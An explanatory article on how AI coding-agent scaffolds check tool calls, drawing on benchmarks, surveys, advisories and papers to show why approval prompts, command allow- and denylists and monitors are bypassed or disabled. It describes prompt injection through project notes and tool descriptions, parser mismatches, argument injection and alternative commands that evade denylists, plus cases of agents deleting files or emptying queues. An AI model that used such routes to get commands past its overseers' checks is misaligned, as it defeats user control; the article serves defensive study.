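# Why safety checks added to AI agent scaffolds keep getting bypassed

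## How an agent's action passes from model to machine

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act on a computer. The model only produces text. The software reads that text, recognises requests to edit a file or start a program, carries them out and returns the outcome. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or a harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds and define the scaffold as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that calls the model, the tools, the handling of context, the safety controls, and the points where users can add extensions.

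Scaffolds differ in size by orders of magnitude. Mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline, has roughly 100 lines of Python around a single tool, while OpenAI's Codex had reached about 1.1 million lines of Rust by July 2026. Most of the extra code in the big products is for user experience, extensions and safety, and does little to help the agent finish tasks. The safety code includes the checks that people keep bypassing. Most of the public evidence about those checks comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, partly because the source code for many of them is public.

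### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to correct a function that formats dates and then run the project's tests.

The scaffold first assembles the model's context from the request, standing instructions, parts of the repository, the history so far and a description of each available tool. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the first of five stages in a loop. The model then reads the context and plans an action, the scaffold authorises and executes it, and the result feeds into the next turn. The scaffold can block an action as early as the assembly stage by leaving a tool out of the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a deny rule that names a whole tool does this, so the model never receives the tool's description.

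The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and its arguments. For the edit, the arguments are a file path, the old text and the new text. For the tests, the only argument is the string `npm test`. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) calls this a tool proposal, which fits because nothing on the machine has changed yet. Up to this point, only the model could have prevented the action, by not requesting it.

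Next, the scaffold parses the reply. If the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the text goes to the user, as shown in a ten-line algorithm in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). If it does, the parser turns the call into data that the rest of the program can handle, and can reject a malformed call. For example, when a reply is cut off at the length limit, Pi, a deliberately minimal scaffold, marks every tool call in it as failed without running any, because incomplete arguments can still pass validation.

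The permission check comes next. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a scaffold may apply permission checks, policy rules, argument validation or a human decision before a tool runs. Claude Code first runs hooks, small programs that a user or company registers to inspect each call. A call that a hook approves is still subject to the deny and ask rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. It compares the rules with the path for the edit and the command text for the tests.

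If no rule settles the matter and the session is in manual mode, the developer sees a prompt showing the command and a choice of answers. "Yes" runs the command once, and "no" refuses it. Another answer saves a rule that covers similar commands in every later session in that repository. Some prompts also offer an answer that hands later decisions to a classifier. Anthropic states that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the model's prompt influence what it attempts but do not change what the scaffold permits.

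An approved call goes to a dispatcher, which passes it to the code that implements the tool. The edit goes to a function inside the scaffold, which can still reject it. In several products, the function fails unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file, and Claude Code confirms when it opens the file that the path still leads to the location the check approved. The test command goes to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, both routes lead to the same files, but a different layer governs each.

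In the execution stage, the edit is written to disk, but the test command is still a string. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell. The shell parses the string independently and starts whatever programs it names. From this point, only the operating system can block an action, through ordinary file permissions or through a sandbox if someone has enabled one. The test runner loads the project's tests, which may open files, start further processes or contact the network under the original approval, without another tool call. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude Code's file rules do not apply to a script that opens files itself.

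Finally, the scaffold collects the output, appends it to the history and calls the model again. Many scaffolds also keep a record on disk. OpenHands, an open-source agent, writes every event to a persistent log, one file per event, whereas Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps no append-only audit log. Logging doesn't block any actions, and a log of tool calls contains the command and its output but usually not which files the tests touched while they ran.

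### The kinds of check

A course at UT Austin classifies permission systems by two questions, what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. Products mix the answers, but the questions are a useful starting point.

Approval prompts belong to the second. Google's Gemini CLI offers four settings: a read-only planning mode, a mode that prompts for each call, one that approves edits but still prompts for shell commands, and one that approves everything. The last two are forms of auto-approve, in which the scaffold skips some or all confirmations. They appeal to users because a long task can generate many prompts and people tire of reading them.

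Command lists reduce the number of approval prompts by comparing the text of a command with an allowlist of permitted commands or a denylist of forbidden ones. Codex's rules assign a command prefix one of three outcomes (allow, prompt or forbid), and a rule can include sample commands that Codex tests when it loads the file. Hermes matches commands against 47 dangerous patterns, plus a list of twelve that still applies after the user has chosen to approve everything.

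Path limits confine reading or writing to certain directories, typically the folder where the user started the agent. Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, complicate this check because the requested path and the real file can be in different directories. In Claude Code, an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the real file match it, while a deny rule applies if either matches. Network limits block outgoing connections by default or allow only connections to listed domains. Tool permissions determine which tools the model may call and which outside suppliers of tools it may use.

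A repository can contain settings for the agent itself, including rules that grant permissions and hooks that run programs. Any contributor may have written these settings, so the scaffold needs the user to decide whether to trust the project before it applies them. Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user accepts a trust dialog. It applies the project's deny and ask rules regardless, because they can only restrict what the agent does.

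A monitor reads the agent's actions and judges whether they are acceptable. It may be a program, a person or another model. In Codex, a separate model session called Guardian can review a command that would otherwise need the user's approval. It assesses the exact planned action against a written policy, and Codex treats a timeout or an unreadable verdict as a refusal. OpenHands combines several analysers and uses the most severe verdict. One of them relies on the agent's own rating of how risky its action is, which is unreliable if the agent itself is misbehaving. Some of the others apply fixed rules that do not depend on the agent's honesty.

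Zhu and colleagues' list of ten mechanisms also includes filters for injected instructions, read-only modes and audit logs. Few scaffolds have all of them. Aider asks for confirmation but doesn't assess risk automatically. By default, Mini-SWE-agent limits only steps, cost, time and repeated formatting errors. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode's security consists of permission checks inside the agent's own logic, with no separate sandbox.

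### Untrusted text and outside tools

After the test run, the model reads the output in its context alongside the developer's request. *Authority Is Not a String* counts only three inputs as trusted in such a session: the user's request, the system prompt the developer configured, and the user's private settings. File contents, command output and project configuration are untrusted, because other people can write them.

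Prompt injection exploits that mixture. Someone places text in material the agent will read, such as a source file comment or a web page, and steers the agent towards actions its user did not request. Since the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, the paper treats every tool call as an untrusted request, and its proposed scaffold uses a record outside the conversation to look up what the agent may do.

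*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which concerns what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. A check in the scaffold is therefore useful even if nobody ever solves prompt injection, as long as the check can't be bypassed.

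Outside tools add more to check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting agents to external tools and data, and eight of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied support it. When the model calls an MCP tool, the scaffold sends the request to a server, which may be another program on the same machine or a service elsewhere. The scaffold handles the tool's name, the arguments and the reply, but the server controls what happens in between. The server also provides the tool's description, which goes into the model's context and can carry an injection. Hermes scans MCP descriptions for that reason.

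### An older standard

Computer security settled on a demanding standard for this kind of check half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined shared computers whose users did not all hold the same clearance. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. Earlier defences were designed to keep outsiders out and did not protect against such a user.

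The report's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that a system should check every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list is like a matrix with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. The mechanism that enforces it must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

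Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement turned off, so the machine did not always apply the check. If the operating system itself counts as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. Anderson also saw little chance of securing a system later if its designers had left security out at the start.

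In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder generalised the second requirement as the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. This included access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also distrusted schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. Another of their principles gives a reason to prefer allowlists of commands to denylists. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in one that excludes things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

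A large scaffold fails Anderson's third requirement if the whole program counts as the check, but that standard may be too strict because the code that decides on permissions can be far smaller. Hermes keeps its command policy in an approval module of about 3,200 lines, which a determined team could review. It also fixes its approve-everything setting at start-up so that an injected extension cannot switch it on later. But a small module helps only if the rest of the program cannot skip or alter it, which depends on what that other code has the power to do.

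### Why one fault can expose the whole machine

A coding agent can usually do anything its user can, because it is an ordinary program that a developer starts, and the operating system gives it the developer's own rights. The agent needs these rights to edit the developer's files, run the developer's tools and often use stored credentials. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequence in agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine. The parser, the dispatcher, the extension loader, the network client and the permission gate all run with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them. The agent can be unsafe even when each part is correct. For example, loading a harmless extension is still unsafe if the loader runs the extension's set-up code before the permission gate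 runs.

Pi's built-in tools run with the user's full permissions, and its developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the same process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Other products have the operating system confine the commands the agent runs, so at least that limit is enforced outside the scaffold's own code.

Outsiders learn of such faults mostly through security advisories, in which a vendor or maintainer describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and usually names the release that fixes it. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score out of ten. CVE-2025-53773, a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, scores 7.8, and Rashidi confirmed the record and the patched version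 in that database. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories for OpenClaw alone. Such a count depends partly on how hard people have looked, so it is a poor way to rank products, but the advisories give researchers plenty of repaired flaws to compare.

These faults also matter for AI control, the part of AI safety that designs safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to cause harm. These safeguards rely on restrictions and monitors outside the model, and a monitor inside the scaffold can check only the actions the scaffold passes to it.

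The same few failures recur across products. A check parses a command differently from the program that runs it. An approval stays in force after the thing it covered has changed. A check covers one route to a resource but leaves another open. A new tool or connection is added without a check. Users also switch a working check off or never switch it on, an easy mistake when about half the mechanisms that Zhu and colleagues confirmed across 40 products are opt-in.

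## How common weak and disabled checks are

The broadest count of these checks comes from HarnessSecurity-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026. They checked 40 coding agents, 27 open-source and 13 closed, for ten mechanisms: auto-approve, network isolation, command allowlists, command denylists, permissions for MCP tools, filters for injected instructions, path limits, read-only mode, audit logs and project trust. Two researchers and three language models independently rated all 400 pairs of agent and mechanism, using documentation and, where they had it, source code. At least three of the five raters agreed on 382 ratings, and a panel of three researchers decided the other 18.

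In the ratings, 205 cases have a confirmed mechanism, 83 are confirmed to have none, and 112 are unresolved. Of the 205 mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on, 64 are on by default but can be turned off, and 32 are always on. Half of the always-on mechanisms are audit logs, which don't block anything.

The figure of 109 overstates the problem, because two of the ten types of mechanism ought to be opt-in. Auto-approve removes checks, so a product is safer if it starts with the mode off, as 26 of the 30 products that offer it do. A read-only mode stops a coding agent from writing code, so it makes sense that 30 of 31 products leave it off by default. Without those two types, 53 of the remaining 144 confirmed mechanisms are opt-in, a little over a third. In those cases, a developer who keeps the default settings works without a protection the product already includes.

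Raters left a rating unresolved when the evidence was thin or contradictory, and they were told not to assume a check was absent just because the evidence didn't mention it. They could not resolve 53.1% of the ratings for closed products, compared with 15.9% for open-source ones. For injection filters, they could not resolve the rating for any closed product. Someone choosing a closed product often can't find out from public material which checks it has, let alone whether they work.

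### Auto-approve under attack

To measure what the mechanisms do during an attack, Zhu and colleagues ran six products: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They chose open-source products with at most one missing or unresolved mechanism, so the sample leans towards better-equipped products. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2.

Each of the 23 tasks starts with a legitimate request, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The attack is in the project documentation, instruction files, tool descriptions, stored records or outside services. In one task, the user wants a job scheduler that retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes describe emptying the job queue as a required step.

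After each run, one set of programs checks whether the agent did the work, and another examines files, databases, recorded events and whatever an outside server received for specified harmful effects. Task utility is the share of work checks that pass, and the attack success rate is the share of harm checks that detect harm. The team repeated each combination of task, product and setting ten times in fresh containers, for 2,500 planned trials and 81,155 tool calls. They left out audit logs and tested the other nine mechanisms both on and off wherever a product allowed it.

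The auto-approve comparison was between skipping confirmations and having a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, review each permission request against fixed criteria.

| Product | Attack success with reviewer | Attack success with auto-approve | Task utility with reviewer | Task utility with auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
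| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100.0% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen Code | 0.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| All six | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

With auto-approve on, the products together finished more work but were less safe. Nearly all the gain in finished work came from gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Claude Code finished slightly less work and Gemini CLI only slightly more, while attack success rose to 100% in both. With the reviewer in place, Gemini CLI let through two of 60 harmful effects and still passed 94.6% of its work checks, so review does not have to interfere with the work.

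Codex was the only product where most attacks succeeded even with the reviewer. All six products used the same reviewer and criteria, so the most likely explanation is that fewer of the harmful actions in Codex produced a request for the reviewer to judge.

The auto-approve result comes from two tasks and six harmful effects, repeated many times. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance and used the same ones under both settings, so an attacker who adapted to each product might do better against the reviewer. But most ordinary work contains no attack, so 95.6% is not the chance that an unattended agent does damage.

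Command lists, path limits, tool permissions and project trust also lowered attack success in the benchmark. Network and read-only limits did too, but they reduced finished work more. In gptme, the only product that allowed a direct comparison, filtering for injected instructions lowered attack success only from 16 of 60 checks to 14. The filter looks for explicit injection patterns in tool output and adds a warning, but the benchmark's attacks resemble ordinary project instructions.

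### Why people stop checking

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Unlike models, people get bored reviewing requests, but the high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a single prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

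The company was making a case for its own product, a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own files may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

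Research from outside the company has found similar problems. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

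Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else.

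Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This correlation in a volunteer sample doesn't show that knowing about the danger makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make them much more careful.

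Incentives explain much of this, since each prompt takes time now, while the harm it might prevent is rare and usually invisible. One of Salerno's interviewees said that constant prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that products show the most information for file edits and whole plans, and the least for shell commands, which usually appear as a raw line of text. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans surely reflect taste in software design rather than safety concerns, but the rejections show that users will say no when they can assess what they are approving.

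Users who tire of permission prompts can avoid them in several ways. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses all permission checks.

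Users seem to auto-approve more as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a usage study by Anthropic, new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and experienced users a larger share. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users in the same study also interrupted the agent more often, so they have not simply stopped watching, although an interruption can come after the command has run.

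### Reports of damage

Surveys and benchmarks don't show how often weak or disabled checks lead to lost work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 scaffolds. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for approving everything. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a flaw with no demonstrated effect. Among the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable.

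The researchers assigned causes to each report, often more than one. The scaffold contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105. In 147 reports an existing guardrail failed:

- In 77, the agent used a shell command to do something that the rules on its file tools would have stopped.
- In 52, a filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect.
- In 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it.

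By comparison, auto-approved actions appeared in 80 reports, and prompts too unclear to judge appeared in 31. Checks that failed therefore appear more often in these reports than checks that users switched off. This may not be true of agents in general, because users have more reason to report a bug in a guardrail than a problem that is mostly their own fault for disabling it. The 83 reports of flaws without demonstrated effects probably also raise the scaffold's share. Nobody knows how many sessions went without trouble, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm for any product.

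Failed checks and disabled checks also make each other more common. Zhong and colleagues count 130 reports in which a fixed policy was too permissive or too strict for the task. When a sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough such offers users turn the sandbox off. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

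Only 11 of the 290 reports came from the National Vulnerability Database. Most came from GitHub issue pages, where users report bugs. A count of official vulnerabilities would miss nearly all of these reports, partly because no vulnerability catalogue covers mistakes like a model deleting the wrong folder.

### What advisories can count

Advisories do have one advantage over users' reports, which is that many of them lead to the code that fixed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues used this to ask whether flaws in agent scaffolds repeat. They gathered all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable code they could scan. They sorted weaknesses into five categories:

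- Prompt handling: untrusted text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were trusted.
- Tool and skill execution: text from a model or user shapes a command, a file path or an extension that the scaffold loads.
- Permission and isolation: an action reaches further into the machine than it should.
- Network and communication: the scaffold sends a request to the wrong place or leaks a secret in a log.
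- Authentication and authorisation: the scaffold acts without checking who is asking.

Bypassed authorisation was the most common specific fault, with 77 advisories, followed by file paths that lead outside the permitted folder (31) and command injection (30). Maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 146 of the 446 advisories as high or critical severity.

The team then wrote rules, which it calls ClawAudit, for Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that scan source code for risky patterns. They based the rules on the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them once on the 217 that came later. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later advisories with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The new rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, which is good evidence that OpenClaw's developers kept making the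 same kinds of mistake.

The scoring was generous, though. A detection counted if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed, even for the wrong reason. On OpenClaw's live code, the two extended tools flagged 3,473 and 3,756 places. A reviewer examined 25 from each and judged that six of the 50 matched the weakness the rule described, a precision of 12%. Such rules can help an auditor decide where to look, but a developer who ran them every day would spend most of the time dismissing false alarms.

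The two tools also do poorly on incomplete denylists, with one detecting 37.5% of those advisories and the other 50%. A denylist with a missing entry looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what it should contain. Other faults, such as those involving symbolic links, have a recognisable pattern. Standard Semgrep found none of 15 symbolic-link flaws, while the extended version found 13.

A closed product could have as many flaws as OpenClaw and no advisories, if outsiders cannot read its code or the vendor fixes flaws quietly, so the advisories don't show that OpenClaw is unusually unsafe. They also omit any type of weakness that the maintainers do not yet consider a security problem.

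For several years, academic research on agent security paid little attention to the actions agents take. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records and retained 85 papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025. It assigned 66% of them to the perception layer, which covers attacks on what the model takes in, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes.

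One reviewer classified most of the papers, but a second checked 15 of them and agreed on 94% of the vulnerability types. Changing a few disputed labels would not close the gap. The review stops at the end of 2025, just before the studies by Zhu, Zhang and Zhong and their colleagues appeared. Few researchers had tested command checks before then, so the shortage of published flaws is weak evidence that those checks worked.

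## Checks that read a command differently from the program that runs it

In many of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. The filter had a chance to stop the action, but failed because the scaffold and the shell interpreted the command differently.

### The condition a sound check must meet

Call the action that the agent requests *a*. Let view(*a*) be the information about the action that reaches the check, such as the command's text after any tidying or parsing, and let effect(*a*) be what happens to the machine if the action goes ahead. A check is sound if it meets this condition:

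**For every action *a*, if check(view(*a*)) = allow, then effect(*a*) is permitted.**

The condition restricts only what a check may allow, so a check that refuses everything is sound but useless. Engineers want a sound check that also allows most legitimate work.

The check's only input is the view, so it must return the same result for any two actions that share a view. Suppose that actions *a* and *b* have the same view, but the effect of *a* is permitted and the effect of *b* is forbidden. If the check allows *a*, it also allows *b*, which makes it unsound. A sound check must therefore refuse both, and it can allow a view only if every action that could have produced that view has a permitted effect. Better rules cannot supply information that the view lacks, so the engineers must either improve the view or accept that the check will refuse some harmless actions.

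Fidelity is how accurately a check's view of a command describes what the command will do. Low fidelity weakens review by people and models as well as by programs, since even a careful person can approve a command they should reject if its description is misleading.

The scaffold's code interprets a command to decide whether to allow it, and the shell parses the approved text again to run it. The check is sound only if both interpret every allowed command the same way, which is hard to guarantee.

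### An order for "1,000"

The same fault can occur outside agent systems. A bakery chain's ordering software might approve orders of up to ten sacks of flour and send larger ones to a manager. If it uses the German convention, in which a comma is the decimal separator, it reads "1,000" as one and approves the order. The warehouse software, which uses the English convention, reads it as one thousand.

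An employee types "1,000". The check reads this as 1, which is below the limit of ten, and allows the order, so the warehouse ships 1,000 sacks. In the notation above, view(*a*) is 1 and effect(*a*) is the delivery of 1,000 sacks. Both programs do what their developers intended, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

Some obvious repairs fail. Lowering the limit from ten sacks to five doesn't help, because the check still reads the order as one sack. Adding "1,000" to a list of forbidden entries stops that order but not one for "2,000". Refusing every number that contains a comma works, but employees then have to retype those orders without the comma. The company could also send the warehouse the number that the check computed instead of the original text. Some of the sturdier scaffold designs are based on this idea.

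If the two conventions were swapped, the check would read one thousand where the warehouse reads one. A manager would get a pointless request to approve a single sack, someone would complain, and the company would fix the software. Ordinary use tends to expose disagreements that block harmless actions. A disagreement that lets harmful actions through can go unnoticed for years, until an order triggers it by accident or someone who knows about the fault exploits it.

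### Where the two readings diverge

A check and a shell can interpret a command differently in far more ways than two programs can interpret a number differently, because the shell rewrites the command before acting on it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, runs nested commands and inserts their output, and splits the result into words. These are documented features that ordinary scripts depend on.

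The simplest checks search the raw text of a command for forbidden patterns. The same command can be written in many ways, so a pattern written for one spelling will miss others. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of eleven agents by the security company Adversa AI. The survey found that ten had either no automatic command filter or one that a rewritten command could pass, while the eleventh parsed commands and asked about unclear ones.

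Cleaning the text before the check can make matters worse. Developers strip out details that seem irrelevant so that a single rule can cover many harmless variations of a command. But this can also make commands that do different things look the same to the check. If the code removes something that matters to the shell, the check evaluates the cleaned command while the shell runs the original. The flour company would have this problem if its check deleted everything after the comma and then approved an order for "1".

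A proper parser, which breaks a command into its grammatical parts, avoids many of these errors but can introduce its own, as happened in Mistral's coding agent Vibe. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the flaw among five advisories on agent software published between 13 and 16 October 2026. Vibe used a ready-made parser for Bash, a widely used shell, to classify each command before deciding whether it could run without asking. The parser was static, meaning that it analysed the text without running anything. It treated one part of the command as plain data, so Vibe recognised only the harmless, permitted command that came with it and approved the whole line. Bash then turned the data back into a command and executed it.

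The flaw, CVE-2026-109429, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Mistral fixed it in version 2.25.4, released on 12 September 2026, about a month before the advisory. A static parser can follow Bash's grammar correctly and still make this mistake, because the text is data until Bash processes it.

Vibe's check relied on an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes in an allowlist usually show up as refusals, but this holds only if the scaffold identifies the command correctly. If the scaffold misreads a command, it can match the command to a legitimate entry, and the allowlist then fails as silently as a denylist would. Cornelißen concludes that an allowlist protects a user only as well as the agent can parse commands.

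The last kind of mismatch does not require a shell. It occurs when one program passes a value to another and the second program interprets it as an option, which is a setting given to a program when it starts. Most programs recognise options by the way they are written. The Claude Agent SDK for Python, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents, had this fault. An application could resume an earlier session by giving the toolkit the session's identifier, which the toolkit passed to Anthropic's command-line program without checking its form. If the value was written like an option, the command-line program treated it as one.

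The fault was serious because some options change the program's configuration. Cornelißen explains that an attacker could use it to define an MCP server, whose start-up command the program would run at launch. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026) also reports that this could get around the toolkit's permission controls. The attacker did not need to deceive the model, because the damage could occur before the model requested any tool.

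The flaw, CVE-2026-96620, has a critical rating, but few applications met the conditions for an attack. Both reports state that it affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from an untrusted source, such as a web form. Developers who generated and stored their own identifiers were safe. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.121 on 17 July 2026 and published the advisory on 16 October. The three-month delay was long, but anyone who updated regularly already had the fix when the details became public.

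Independent researchers found related faults under stricter rules at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays people who demonstrate new vulnerabilities. The organisers added a category for coding agents, excluding attacks that only manipulated the model's output and those that needed a mode without permissions. Rashidi reports that contestants still demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three target products. One vulnerability, which earned 40,000 dollars, was an input-neutralisation bug, in which a program fails to disarm special characters before another component interprets them.

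### Why longer denylists don't solve the problem

Even if a scaffold parsed every command perfectly, its denylist could fail, because many different commands can have the same effect. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studies this problem separately from parsing bugs by assuming that the scaffold applies every rule flawlessly.

A deny rule here is a function that takes a program and its arguments and returns true or false. A denylist blocks a command if any of its rules returns true. An operation is defined by its outcome. It is a function *o* that takes some part of the machine, such as the file system, from an old state *s* to a new state *s′* = *o*(*s*). Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same state, even if they work differently inside. A denylist counts as blocking an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The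 list is fragile if another available command performs the same operation and no rule matches that command.

In one real project, the developers wanted to stop the agent from displaying files that hold passwords and other settings. They wrote six rules, one for each of six common programs that print or search text. Each rule is correct, but the agent can still display the files using other ordinary programs that the rules don't cover.

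To find such gaps at scale, Chen and Lin built a system called ShellSieve. A language model reads a denylist, proposes operations that the list seems meant to prevent, and suggests other commands that would perform them. ShellSieve runs each suggestion in a sandbox and counts a gap only if the resulting state shows that the command performed the operation. If the suggestion fails, the model receives the result and tries again. The tests covered seven kinds of file operation, including reading, writing, deleting and copying, but not network access, which would have required simulated servers.

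Chen and Lin applied ShellSieve to 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which contained 13,332 rules in total. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of gap. More than 44% were fragile at every level of public attention to the project, and more than 46% were fragile for every agent.

Statistical tests confirmed two reasons why some commands that can do harm are missing from blocklists. People who write the lists overlook less familiar commands, and they deliberately leave out some familiar ones because those also have legitimate uses.

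Fully repairing a list that aims to block specific operations would mean adding an average of 217 commands, and its maintainer would have to keep adding more because new software brings new commands. A list that is complete on one developer's laptop may therefore have gaps on a colleague's. The author also gets no signal when the list is complete.

Adding entries to a blocklist doesn't help much with commands that people left off deliberately. A coding agent may need the Python interpreter to test a project, but allowing it also lets the agent do nearly anything a script can do, including deleting files. The list can't block only the harmful uses, because the program's name doesn't show what a script will do.

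The headline range needs care because a list counts as fragile after a single gap, so a list that blocks 99 of 100 ways to delete a file counts the same as one that blocks a single way. Chen and Lin also infer each list's purpose from the commands it blocks, but someone who bans one notoriously destructive command may want to prevent only a common accident, not all deletion.

A command that gets past the denylist doesn't necessarily run, because the user usually gets an approval prompt unless an allow rule covers the command. Chen and Lin consider the prompt weak protection because users accept 93% of requests, and Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command supports their concern. With auto-approve on, there may be no prompt.

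Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security and found a related gap. Every enforcement mechanism in them relies on an honest author to write the policy, and none deals with the author's mistakes. If the policy's list is incomplete, a scaffold can enforce it perfectly and still allow what the author forgot to block.

### What parsing can and can't predict

Parsing is still worthwhile because it lets the scaffold recognise the same command under different spellings, separate several commands on one line, and find commands nested inside others. A rule can then refer to a particular program and its arguments instead of a sequence of characters. This prevents many mistakes that adding more patterns would not reliably catch.

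Parsing recovers a command's structure, but not everything that determines its effect. A variable gets its value only at run time. The same option can be harmless in one program and destructive in another, so the scaffold would need detailed knowledge of every program on the machine. If the command starts a script, the effect depends on the script's contents, which don't appear in the command.

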